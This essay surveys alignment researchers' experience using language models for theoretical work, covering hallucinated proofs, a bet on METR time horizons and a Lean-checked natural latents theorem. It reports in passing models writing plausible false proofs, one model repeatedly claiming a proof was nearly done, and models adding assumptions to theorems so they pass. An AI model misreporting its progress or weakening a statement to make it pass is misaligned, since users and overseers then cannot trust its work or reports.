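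Demski asked the models for proofs, which he had the expertise to check, and their mistakes became harder to spot faster than they became rarer. This is a small, relatively safe version of asking a model for a plan to align superintelligence, which would be much harder to check than a proof. But the evidence for this trend is one person's impressions of a few models, and he hadn't yet tried o3.

One commenter objected that an AI that produces slop just doesn't work very well. The commenter argued that if its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for improving itself should fail too, so the dangerous step would never come. Demski answered that a company can quickly test whether changes make its AI perform better now, and discard those that don't. Long-term effects are harder to test, he argued, so the harmful changes that survive will be ones that seem to work. He had watched a developer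 call a new programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then grow steadily less excited over the next few hours. He expects later tools to stay impressive for days or weeks before their users find the faults.

The commenter also argued that honesty wouldn't help much, since a company that heard "I don't know" from its AI might build the superintelligence anyway. Demski conceded that his position depends partly on companies caring about the answer.

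As a remedy, he proposed research on making models more coherent. A coherent model would apply its knowledge in every relevant context, prefer good reasons to rationalisations, and recognise the limits of its knowledge. He hoped to borrow from logical induction, a mathematical account of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. He expected this work to speed up AI development in general, but thought it might still be worth doing because people would make fewer mistakes with the resulting systems.

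### What changed with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4

By mid-2025 Demski had partly changed his mind. In a forum comment he wrote that he had tested models on his research every few months, and that from 2022 to 2024 they were definitely not good enough. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was the first that could take in a large amount of his notes and answer questions about them with reasonable accuracy. Picking up an old project had usually taken him between a day and a week of rereading, and Claude cut that time dramatically. It still tended to make his ideas more clichéd, but its answers were good enough to remind him of what he had written and help him find it. He began taking many more notes.

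This avoids most of the earlier failures. The notes contain the facts, so the model has less need to guess, and the person who wrote the notes checks its answers.

Demski went further with Claude 4 Opus, trying to turn a rough intuition into a proof. He gave the model his notes and latest sketch and asked it to write, in order, the definitions, assumptions, theorem and proof. Claude usually handled the parts that were already clear in the notes, and the next step or two might also be fine and even contain a good idea, but at some point it would go wrong. Demski then revised his notes, either to use the idea or because seeing Claude do something badly had shown him how to do it properly. This often got him writing for a while without help. When he got stuck, he described the difficulty to Claude in as much detail as he could, and writing the description was often more useful than Claude's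 reply.

When Claude couldn't help, Demski sometimes turned to o3-pro. It was even better than Claude at writing false proofs that survived a quick read, and when he questioned a doubtful step, it could produce another plausible but false argument for it. It wasted a lot of his time, but it also sometimes produced the insight he needed when Claude was making silly mistakes.

The comment appeared in a discussion about how easily models can impress people. In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, Thane Ruthenis had argued that a more appealing personality can make a model feel smarter. Ruthenis had at first found some summaries from Deep Research, a report-writing tool, dense and intelligent, but then realised that most of them were slop. Demski accepted that he could be fooled this way too, but thought it less likely for someone who keeps bringing the same serious work to each new model.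 In his view, personality couldn't explain how many correct formulas Claude had written for him.

Demski acknowledged that his task may have been clearer and his notes better than in earlier attempts, and another user asked whether he had simply become more skilled with the models. Skill probably helped, since giving a model organised notes works much better than babbling at it. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Demski believed the weaker Claude 4 Sonnet couldn't handle the same process.

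Another participant concluded more modestly that the models were reliable only about what was already in the notes, and that their occasional good ideas came after Demski had done 90% of the work. That is consistent with Demski's account, in which the models' unaided proofs were still worthless. Even so, the change from 2024 was large, since he had then found the models useless for his research. Tsvi understood him that same year to put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%, so general scepticism about AI does not explain his complaints.

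### Do novices gain more than experts?

Demski has repeatedly said that language models help beginners more than experts. An experienced programmer can already write the code a model offers, with fewer errors. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* he describes a rising "waterline" of expertise below which models are useful. He warns that people overestimate how fast it rises, partly because of Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of noticing a newspaper's mistakes about one's own subject and then trusting it on everything else.

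The warning also weakens much of the evidence for the claim. Beginners who can't see a model's errors will be satisfied whether or not it has helped them, so somebody has to measure the results. Demski cites a study that did so, *Generative AI at Work* (2023) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. Among more than 5,000 customer-support workers, those with an AI assistant resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by about a third and the most experienced workers hardly at all. In support work, however, the best workers already know most of the answers and others can get them from the assistant, whereas conceptual alignment research has far fewer settled answers.

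Demski's experience with category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, suggests that how much a model helps depends on whether the question is a textbook one or a new one. He used a model as an interactive textbook, double-checked everything, and found no flaw in its explanations. But it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply the ideas in a slightly novel way. Beginners ask more textbook questions, which would explain why they seem to gain more. Demski hadn't yet repeated this test with a reasoning model.

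Reports from experts in neighbouring fields are mixed, and the later ones are more positive. The mathematician Aaron Pixton wrote in 2025 that models couldn't be trusted to restate a paper's results correctly and weren't useful for finding mathematical errors. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported in *Claude's Cycles* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. The same month, the physicist Matthew Schwartz described in *Vibe physics* how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation. The resulting paper took two weeks instead of the usual year.

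These are large gains for people at the top of their fields, so the claim no longer holds as a general rule. Expertise may even have increased the benefit. Schwartz's paper went through more than 110 drafts, and he calls Claude "eager to please", as Demski also complained. A beginner could easily have accepted an early draft that looked finished. But Knuth had a mathematical solution to check, and Schwartz had a calculation. Neither case shows that a model can help an expert decide what "trust" between two agents should mean.

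## Cole Wyeth: from no benefit to a lost bet

Demski's early-2025 complaint about hallucinations was a reply to Cole Wyeth, who was even more sceptical than Demski. Over the following year Wyeth changed his mind about where AI was heading, and lost a public bet on it. His account is easier to date than most because he posted short comments as new models came out, often with a prediction, and admitted when a prediction failed. Wyeth tries to write academic papers whose main claims he can stand by in ten years, but he writes forum posts to learn, and the discussion afterwards often changes his mind again.

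Wyeth is a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, advised by Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that assumes only that some computer program produces everything it observes, including its rewards. It considers every possible program and discards those that contradict its observations so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the weighted programs. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. Researchers therefore study AIXI by proving theorems about it, but they have proved few so far. Wyeth mentions one theorem, which says that AIXI will not keep trying an action forever if it yields the minimum reward.

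### A better search engine

In November 2024 Wyeth wrote that language models seemed to have reached a plateau, possibly a year earlier. Benchmark scores were still rising, but he gave them little weight because developers train models to do well on the tests and the questions sometimes leak into the training data. He gave more weight to his own experience. He found the models useful for practically nothing except broad introductions to unfamiliar programming libraries and help with simple bugs, and that list had hardly grown in a year or two.

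A programmer disagreed, saying that o1 and the latest Claude had raised their gain from 5–10% to between 30% and 100%, depending on the task. Wyeth answered that slightly wrong code that told him what functions to call was essentially a more useful search engine. He added that he couldn't get the latest Claude in Canada, so his experience tended to be a couple of months out of date. Another user pointed out that Anthropic did offer Claude there. Wyeth and the programmer may have been describing different models as well as different work.

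In early 2025 Wyeth guessed that language models had "0.99x'ed" his productivity, because he was occasionally tempted to try them and they only very rarely fixed a bug. In a 40-hour week, that would be a loss of 24 minutes. He explained that the figure was close to 1 because he didn't use the models much, and that it did not mean they were almost useful.

### Built to seem smart

Wyeth argued that so many people disagreed with him because AI companies put a great deal of money and talent into making models seem smart, particularly to the technically minded people who use them most. When people optimise a measure hard enough, it tends to stop tracking what it was supposed to measure (Goodhart's law), so models are probably less smart than they seem, especially to their target audience. He had begun to suspect that models weren't really good for anything except seeming smart. He thought that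 many users did worse than his 0.99 because a model acted on them as a "superstimulus", something so attractive that they kept using it whether or not it helped.

One person who replied to Wyeth, apparently the alignment researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, used language models throughout their personal and professional life and called the productivity gains "immense". They considered hallucination a small drawback of something enormously useful, like spam and misinformation on the internet, and were 95% certain that Wyeth was "leaving value on the table". They agreed with him, however, that language models weren't generally intelligent in the sense that AIXI is.

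Someone else questioned the comparison with the internet. A website's address gives some idea of how far to trust it, and simple factual claims online are usually right. It is harder to predict when a model will make something up, and its answer may come without a source.

Wyeth's argument is a good reason to discount first impressions, but it doesn't establish how large the discount should be. If a model seems smart partly because of real ability and partly because of polish, a company that wants it to seem smarter will improve whichever is easier to improve. Polish can do little to make a broken program seem good, because the program has to run, but it can do much more for a weak definition or philosophical argument. Wyeth's argument is therefore strongest for conceptual research, and it fits Demski's experience of proofs that became more convincing faster than they became correct. Wyeth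 needed evidence about the use of models to conclude that they are good for nothing else, and he had little because he seldom used them.

The reply is weak in a different way, because it doesn't name a task, a model or a result, and someone who had fallen for a superstimulus would also report immense gains. The 95% is somebody else's judgement of Wyeth's work. In July 2025 Wyeth drew attention to a trial in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to speed them up but were slower with them. If people can be wrong about whether a tool helps or hurts, the trial counts against confident reports of large gains, but also against a guess of 0.99.

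### "Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?"

In a February 2025 essay, Wyeth had also made a claim that other people could check, writing that language models had "never done anything important". He said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had made no new connection in any area of science, despite having memorised more than any human could. Ten days later, Demski and Wyeth jointly posted a question, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?*, asking for counterexamples. Wyeth predicted that there were none. Demski thought it plausible, though not certain, that there were some.

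The post opens with a story that Demski had heard second-hand. A chemist was stuck on one step in making a compound and had found no help online. A language model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a different setup, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up online, but even knowing the details, the chemist couldn't find anyone discussing it. Demski drew only a "weak conclusion", that the model had learned enough about how related reactions work to work out the fix itself. A failed search can't rule out an obscure source, and neither the chemist nor the model is named.

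To support his view, Demski cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones. The model could identify the city as Paris, although no single training example contained that fact. Demski acknowledged that the setup was artificial, since the researchers already knew the answer. The experiment shows that a model can combine scattered facts to infer one it was not given, which is a necessary step towards a new insight but still far from one.

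The early answers had similar problems. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist with close to 30,000 citations, had reported that o1-pro produced a novel idea for immunotherapy. Other users noted that he was a keen supporter of OpenAI and an early tester of its models, and one asked whether the idea had worked. Google's "co-scientist" system had given a team studying drug-resistant bacteria five hypotheses, one of which matched the team's unpublished finding. But a commenter found that the team had published a related result earlier and had given it to the system.

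A stronger example was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that had a language model write millions of programs and kept improving the best ones. It worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. In an eight-dimensional grid with three positions in each dimension, or 6,561 points in total, FunSearch found a set of 512, beating the previous record of 496. Anyone can check the set, and mathematicians had wanted a larger one before the system existed. The objection was that the model had only supplied candidate programs to a larger search, and that the researchers hadn't kept producing theorems with it. Another user answered that DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve built on this work.

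The most useful exchange was about a mathematics paper by Robert Ghrist and two co-authors. According to the commenter who raised it, language models had suggested an interesting conjecture for the paper and found a clearer proof of it than the authors' own. They had also produced many wrong proofs, which the authors had to weed out. The commenter argued that human insight often works this way too. A mathematician trying to generalise a result may think of five half-formed ideas, reject four and discover something else while failing at the fifth. If a model supplies the candidates and a person filters them, both have contributed to the insight. People who give the human all the credit until a model can do everything alone will be surprised when gradual progress looks to them like a sudden leap.

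Wyeth said that the example shifted his view slightly. But the humans had proved the result first, and it might not have been new. He also suspected that the authors had been experimenting with the models out of curiosity. He would have been more convinced if mathematicians who worked with models began to outdo those who worked alone. He had tried models interactively in his own research, though much less persistently. He wrote that it became very easy to feel that a model was "almost useful", but that after endless attempts it never became useful for mathematics, and he suspected that the feeling was an illusion.

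That is Wyeth's clearest report on his own theoretical work, and it describes a trap that could catch a user who isn't especially gullible. Each near miss seems to justify another attempt. But a model that is about to become useful would also produce near misses, so the user can't tell from the feeling alone whether it is an illusion or an early stage of progress. The only way to find out is to try again with later models, as Demski did every few months.

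### Moving towards Wyeth's standard

Wyeth had said he would be wrong about mathematics if a model proved an open conjecture that mathematicians cared about and that nobody had made up for the purpose. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported something close. He and a colleague were studying a matrix that changes with a parameter θ. They wanted to show that its largest eigenvalue, a number between 0 and 1, couldn't start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1 for a long time.

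GPT-5's first answer was confident and wrong. Aaronson explained the mistake, and after half an hour of corrections the model suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. An eigenvalue of 0.999999 adds a million to this sum, while one of 0.5 adds only 2, so the sum shows how close the largest eigenvalue is to 1. The sum is also a ratio of two expressions in θ, both of limited complexity, which restricts how it can vary with θ. Aaronson thought he and his colleague would have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. He would have called the idea clever if it had come from a student.

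Wyeth wrote that anything slightly more convincing would change his mind. He became less impressed when Aaronson updated his post to say that the trick should have been obvious and that a human had since found a better one, which also settled a question the paper had left open. Wyeth suggested that GPT-5 might have slowed the research overall by helping to get a weaker paper out faster, though he guessed that it had still helped. But the better trick came after Aaronson had made the work public, so the early paper may have prompted it.

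In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved an open problem from the Conference on Learning Theory without mathematical help from the researchers. Wyeth thought this might be the first result to meet his standard. A commenter who followed mathematics was less surprised, because models could by then sometimes solve problems that were "not too hard in retrospect" by applying well-known techniques where nobody had thought to. People were still adding answers to Demski and Wyeth's question in 2026, including the problem that Claude solved for Knuth. AI proofs of famous open problems have since refuted the part of Wyeth's claim about theorems.

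These proofs don't settle a narrower version of the claim. In the discussion of Aaronson's paper, one participant expected models to become useful for proving or disproving conjectures but not for inventing new mathematical concepts. An alignment theorist trying to define an agent needs the concept first. Another participant thought it mattered whether the model or the human had done the deep thinking. Wyeth agreed, but pointed out that "no deep thinking" was a different claim from "no novel insights", and that people should notice if they were switching from one to the other.

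### The bet with Kokotajlo

Wyeth's bet was about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve of the form

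P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t = h the model succeeds half the time. At the easy end, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), is a task that takes a person a few seconds: picking out which of several files is likely to contain a password. GPT-2, from 2019, could do it.

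Kwa and colleagues found that the best model of early 2025 had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Eight hours was a little over three doublings away, so on that trend a model would reach that in early 2027.

Wyeth didn't believe the trend would last. In April 2025 he published *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an attack on people who extended lines on graphs to predict human-level AI before 2030. His main target was *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress whose lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He also attacked nearly everything the forum's users had written about it. Two of the scenario's authors objected that their forecasts didn't mainly depend on METR's graph. Wyeth thought his own tone was a little too combative.

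Wyeth bet Kokotajlo that METR's measured horizon would not reach eight hours by 2027. He expected progress to stall somewhere between four and sixteen hours, because a longer task would require a model to build a sophisticated understanding of that particular problem. One critic replied that this was true of humans, but a language model might instead retrieve a stored template for the solution. Nobody knew how long a task could get before that stopped working. The critic was willing to bet on eight hours too, but thought models might get far beyond it and remain "solvers of already solved problems".

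If the critic was right, Kokotajlo could win without models getting any better at original research. The bet was a poor test of the belief that had led Wyeth to make it, though it was a good way to find out whether the trend would continue.

### How he came to expect to lose

Wyeth began to waver within weeks. In May 2025 he asked *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* when the same model did poorly on another of METR's charts. He wasn't sure whether to conclude that the trend was continuing. Around the same time he named two events that would "just about convert" him: METR's trend continuing, and a new reasoning model easily finishing the game Pokémon without special help.

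A week later he was questioning his position. METR's early results for o3 and another OpenAI model had made him more confident that the trend was holding. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon, but its operator kept improving the supporting software during the run. Wyeth therefore didn't count the result as evidence of a smarter model. A critic doubted that Pokémon was much of a test, since a player can't lose progress and will usually stumble forward eventually. AlphaEvolve, which Google announced the same month, also surprised Wyeth. He wrote that he was now less willing to dismiss very short timelines, meaning forecasts that human-level AI would arrive within a few years.

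His views went back and forth. That June he still thought artificial general intelligence would probably arrive no earlier than 2040. In August he suspected that much recent progress was illusory, and predicted that METR's measurements would show this before the eight-hour mark. By December he increasingly trusted the straight line on METR's graph because it had kept holding, and thought he might lose the bet. He also complained that he was unhealthily aware of his reputation as the forum's sceptic, when he was often confused and held his beliefs rather weakly.

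Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at that point, about five hours. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at around 14.5 hours, nearly twice what Kokotajlo needed and about a year earlier than the original trend implied. Wyeth announced that Kokotajlo had "easily won". For a couple of months he had expected to lose, but the size of the score surprised him. Both men had hoped Kokotajlo would be wrong, since they regard fast progress as dangerous. Kokotajlo asked for the money to go to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Wyeth added a note to his April 2025 post saying it looked like he had been wrong.

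The estimate was very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, so the lower end was below the threshold. The interval was this wide largely because the test had too few tasks hard enough for the model. A month earlier, one of the measure's main authors had warned in a note published by METR (2026) that many people overstated its precision. He added that a time horizon measures the human labour a task involves, not how long an AI can work on its own. Half the attempts at tasks of that length also fail. In August 2025, the best horizon at 50% success was a little over two hours, but the horizon at 80% success was only 26 minutes.

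Wyeth was far from the only person to underestimate AI progress. METR estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling every three and a half months, twice as fast as the trend he had bet against. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher says that the software engineering forecasts they made for the year on 14 January felt much too conservative a month later.

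### His forecast and his own work

Losing the bet confirmed a change of mind that Wyeth had already described. Less than a year after his February 2025 essay on language models, he wrote that the essay didn't seem to hold up very well. He had underestimated how far reasoning models could go. In particular, he had doubted that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, would work with the basic techniques that had worked for predicting text.

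He offered two explanations for the mistake. His expertise in subjects such as AIXI might not be much help in predicting AI progress, compared with direct experience of the models. He also thought that optimism might have biased his reasoning, because he had hoped that certain technical obstacles would stop the AI companies and hadn't wanted to believe the companies were competent enough to overcome them. Sceptics, like enthusiasts, can be suspected of wishful thinking, since someone who fears powerful AI has a motive to believe that models are useless.

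After the bet, he wrote that very short timelines were more likely than not, although he still gave much later dates substantial probability. He planned to move to research that would produce results sooner. He said this change didn't rest mainly on METR's score. Some of his more specific predictions had held up, such as that it would be difficult to get models to reason in internal numerical signals instead of words.

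His estimate of how useful models were to him changed much less. In September 2025 he wrote that he now, "somewhat newly", found them useful as a fuzzy search engine for working out what to type into a real one. This included searches for his research but "certainly does not include DOING research". Ten months earlier he had already called them a better search engine, though he was talking about code. He said his most common reason for not using a model was that he didn't trust it, and he wanted the forum to label posts written with a model's help.

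When Wyeth conceded the bet, he didn't mention models helping with AIXI. His opinion of public evidence, such as test scores and other people's results, had changed. But his opinion of the models as research tools depended on his own use of them, and he used them little. So it would be wrong to count him as a sceptic who was won over by trying a better model on his theory.

The two beliefs are also compatible. METR tests models mostly on software tasks, while a theorist of AIXI may spend a month working out which theorem is worth proving. A model could complete a two-day programming job and still be no help with choosing a theorem. But Wyeth's low estimate is only weak evidence that the models of 2026 are no help, because his detailed complaints date from 2025 or earlier.

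One participant in his threads had a better experience in algorithmic information theory, the field on which AIXI is built. They were writing about how to construct efficient codes when some of the relevant computations may never finish. OpenAI's o3 found the idea for a "dovetailing" procedure, which runs many computations a little at a time so that an endless one doesn't block the others. Dovetailing is a standard technique, and the participant proved the result without the model, but they still described the idea as a substantial contribution.

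## Proving theorems about agents, 2025 to 2026

In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether anyone was using current models for agent foundations. The user hoped a model might explain its theoretical advances well enough for a skilled person to grasp the key idea, and so help find insights as well as proofs. John Wentworth, who works with David Lorell, evidently wrote the reply that rated models as a better search engine. He wrote that on anything new, the models used relevant-sounding words without a coherent meaning, but he didn't describe any attempts.

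A first impression of Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, posted later in the same thread, was that both were better at things earlier models could already partly do. On 11 August 2026, Lorell published *Redux*, reporting that after about a month of experiments with frontier models, he had a machine-checked proof of a theorem that he and Wentworth had tried and failed to prove themselves.

### The natural latents conjecture

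The theorem is about natural latents, which are summaries of what two sets of observations have in common. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* gives the example of a die's bias. If someone rolls the die 2,000 times, the first thousand rolls help to predict the second thousand only by revealing the bias, so they don't help anyone who already knows it. Either half of the rolls is also enough to estimate the bias fairly well. Wentworth and Lorell study such summaries to find out when two agents that describe the world differently must still share a concept.

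Call the two sets of observations X and Y, and the summary Λ. Three quantities measure how far Λ falls short of being a natural latent:

- I(X;Y|Λ), the information that X and Y still share for someone who knows Λ. This is the mediation error.
- I(Λ;X|Y), what X reveals about Λ to someone who already knows Y. This is a redundancy error.
- I(Λ;Y|X), the same with X and Y swapped.

A latent that does well on these is called "stochastic" because it may contain some randomness of its own. The harder test for a "deterministic" latent replaces the two redundancy errors with H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X alone or Y alone.

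Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give stronger guarantees that agents' concepts will match. In *Natural Latents*, from September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell recall that relying on the stochastic kind had forced them to attach an awkward caveat to everything in an earlier paper. They wanted to show that a good stochastic latent always comes with a deterministic one that is nearly as good, and in April 2025 *$500 Bounty Problem* offered money for a proof. In the form that Lorell eventually proved, the theorem says that some function Γ of the data satisfies

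I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X)]

for every latent Λ, where C is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the data.

Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and thought they had C = 9. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen say they had planned to try for the bounty but studied the published proof for practice instead. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw. One step used an approximation that holds only when two probability distributions are close, and the construction didn't keep them close.

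Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. Two easy candidates for Γ are a constant, whose total error is I(X;Y), and a copy of X, whose total error is H(X|Y). A commenter explained why these can't be enough. Suppose X and Y are eight-bit strings that share their first four bits and are otherwise random. The four shared bits are a perfect latent, but the constant and the copy each have an error of four bits. Harwood and Gillen nearly proved the special case where X and Y are each a fair coin flip. Tens of hours of automated searching on slightly larger cases produced no counterexample. They had no good leads on a general proof and suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

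Models had helped only a little up to this point. While trying to repair their proof, Wentworth and Lorell spent a night going back and forth with a model and got a lemma they hoped to use. They recorded a "small" positive update on the model's usefulness.

### A month of proving

In 2026, Lorell had models translate the mathematics into Lean and look for a proof that Lean would accept. He tried various ways of organising this but doesn't describe them, name the models or say how many attempts he made. He later learned that Resolution, a nonprofit, was doing roughly the same thing. Resolution was set up to align superintelligence with more confidence than experiments alone can give, and it expects a more theoretical approach to allow more automation. Agent-foundations researchers have since joined it, though in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* they decline to endorse all of its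 other work.

The constant in Lorell's proof was 1771, which makes the guarantee very weak. If a stochastic latent had a total error of a thousandth of a bit, the theorem would guarantee only a deterministic latent with an error below 1.8 bits, more information than a coin toss contains. But no earlier valid proof had given any finite constant, and other people soon used models to improve on Lorell's. Claude Fable got the constant down to 698, further Lean proofs reached 517 and then 96, and a rewritten proof by Alexis Olson, which combined several contributors' work, brought it below 7.

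The work also corrected a human guess that the true constant was a little over 1.8, which Lorell, like Harwood and Gillen, had reached numerically. Contributors found distributions that required 1.94, then 1.96, and finally one on a circle of 30 points that required more than 2. Harwood and Gillen couldn't have found the 30-point example because they had searched only distributions in which each variable takes two or three values. An exact computer calculation outside Lean proved that this example requires more than 2.

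At least two other people had tried and failed to do what Lorell did. One had spent about two weeks prompting Fable in the background while doing other work. Fable claimed a similar result, also with a large constant. The user didn't trust it and asked for a Lean version, and for a week Fable kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. After it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, the user gave up, unable to tell how much of the proof was real. The other person had used their leftover computing allowance on the problem each week.

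The failed Fable attempt resembles Wyeth's complaint that models always seem almost useful. This attempt may really have come close, since someone else proved the same theorem with models soon afterwards. Lorell had spent a month working on the problem and on how to use the models, while the others had treated it as a side project. The extra effort probably helped, but one success and two failures are too few to separate its effect from luck or the choice of model.

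Lorell also gained less from the proof than the March questioner had hoped. He declined to write it out in prose, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company". A reader asked why the problem had no common-sense proof, and whether some theory was missing or the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell had no idea. He hadn't studied the proof's internals carefully, which he called both a drawback and an advantage of using Lean. Another exchange was about how small the constant had to be to matter. The reply was that if the true value was around 2, a proof that gave 500 would probably work in a way that explained little about the problem. Smaller constants were therefore useful mainly as a sign that someone was getting closer to the reason the theorem is true.

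### What Lean leaves to the reader

In 2025, Demski proposed that models should supply computer-checkable proofs, because he was losing hours to false ones. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a very long proof, to explain how this saves time. With a Lean proof, a person needs to check only that the Lean statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematics. If it doesn't match, the result is worse than having no proof.

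One reader of *Redux* had Sol and Claude Opus check the file for tricks and confirm that the statement was right. The reader joked that it must be fine unless the AIs were conspiring. Another replied that the AIs wouldn't need to conspire, because a model that reads AI-written text might fall into the same way of thinking as the model that wrote it, including a habit of cheating.

A third reader checked the result more reliably. Before Lorell published, this reader had written a Lean version of the conjecture by hand, and later used Lorell's files and a little connecting code to prove it. The reader also ran the proof through Comparator, a checker that is harder to fool than ordinary Lean. Nobody then had to trust a model's translation of the conjecture. This was a reasonable precaution, because the same reader had seen models add assumptions to a theorem to make it easier to prove.

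Later work on the theorem produced an error of this kind. A contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the result from two sets of observations to any number, looked over the definitions in the Lean file, and was satisfied with them. The contributor then noticed that the proof covered weak natural latents, not the strong ones they had intended. With three sets of observations, a strong natural latent can be recovered from any one set, while a weak one only has to be recoverable from any two together. Lean had accepted the proof because it correctly proved the theorem in the file. The contributor later added the strong version and the versions in between.

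Claude Opus 5 found a smaller mismatch in the work on the constant. It rebuilt the 698 proof from scratch and confirmed that it was complete, but the main theorem in the file still used 1771. The improved number appeared only in a separate result that nobody had yet connected to the theorem.

### Choosing what to prove

Altair points out in *Agent foundations* that mathematicians can accept axioms and theorems that reflect nothing in reality. Researchers in agent foundations need theorems that apply to actual agents. In the natural latents work, for example, somebody had to decide what "nearly as good" should mean.

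In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) changed the measure of error and proved a result that he and Wentworth had failed to prove. The failed proof used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It can grow without limit when one distribution gives almost no probability to something that is likely under the other. The new proof used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average and never exceeds one bit. But a measure that makes a theorem provable isn't necessarily the one that matters for agents. When Wentworth and Lorell first considered changing the measure, they said they would need a principled reason to prefer a particular replacement.

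A similar choice came up in 2026, when one contributor disliked Lorell's theorem because it added the three errors together. They wanted to allow only deterministic latents with a mediation error no larger than the stochastic latent's, and then compare the redundancy errors, which sounds like a cleaner way of saying "nearly as good". Another reader posted a comment by Claude Opus 5 with a counterexample to this proposal.

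Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, so that X and Y share 0.531 bits. Let Λ reveal X one time in a hundred, at random, and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or about 0.526 bits, and its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent can't be blank at random. If it is constant, its mediation error is 0.531 bits, which is slightly over the limit. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of Λ. If Λ reveals X one time in a million, the ratio is a million, so no fixed C works.

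The constant latent is nearly as good as Λ by any ordinary standard, with a total error of 0.531 bits compared with 0.530. The sum in Lorell's theorem reflects this, but the strict limit on mediation doesn't. Claude concluded that the sum was an important part of the theorem and not just a convenience for the proof. It suggested two alternatives that the counterexample doesn't refute, one that allows some slack in the limit and one that weights the mediation error differently in the sum.

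Claude's counterexample helped with choosing a statement, and was more useful than one would expect from Wentworth's March verdict. Claude found it after a person had proposed a precise statement for it to attack. The contributor had already accepted that the strict version was false and was considering a weaker one that still seemed cleaner than the sum. The counterexample couldn't settle whether mediation and redundancy errors matter equally when two agents try to share a concept.

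Wentworth and Lorell had expected the theorem to support almost everything they did next, but one contributor didn't consider it particularly important to the wider research programme. This contributor had spent a great many tokens on it, though little of their own time, and cheerfully admitted to working on it because it was fun and well defined. It is easier to choose a problem for those reasons when attempting a proof takes so little effort.

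### A game against oneself

Most of the difficulty in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* lies in the definitions. Its author wrote it in October 2026 at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor. It treats one person at different times as separate players, called time slices, who may fail to cooperate even when they want the same things.

An earlier post in the project, *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria*, gives the example of Dean, who stays up late because he doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow even if he rests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early night followed by hard work is worth 3 to him, a late night followed by an easy day is worth 1, and the other combinations are worth nothing. Tonight's Dean expects an easy day whatever he does, so he stays up. Tomorrow's Dean is tired and takes it easy. Neither can gain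 by changing only his own choice, so the pattern is a "time-slice Nash equilibrium". It isn't an ordinary Nash equilibrium, because Dean, treated as one player, could change both choices and get 3.

The pattern depends on a false belief, because if Dean did go to bed early, he would gain by working hard the next day. A stricter test therefore requires each slice to choose well in every situation, including those the plan never reaches. The post's main theorem, the one-shot deviation principle, is that changing several slices at once can't improve a plan that passes this test for each slice separately.

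The proof starts by supposing that some other plan does better. Payoffs far in the future count for very little, so the other plan would still do better if it returned to the original after some finite time. At the last point where the two plans differ, switching back to the original choice loses nothing, because no slice gains by departing alone from the original plan. Repeating this removes every difference, so the original plan must be at least as good as the supposedly better one.

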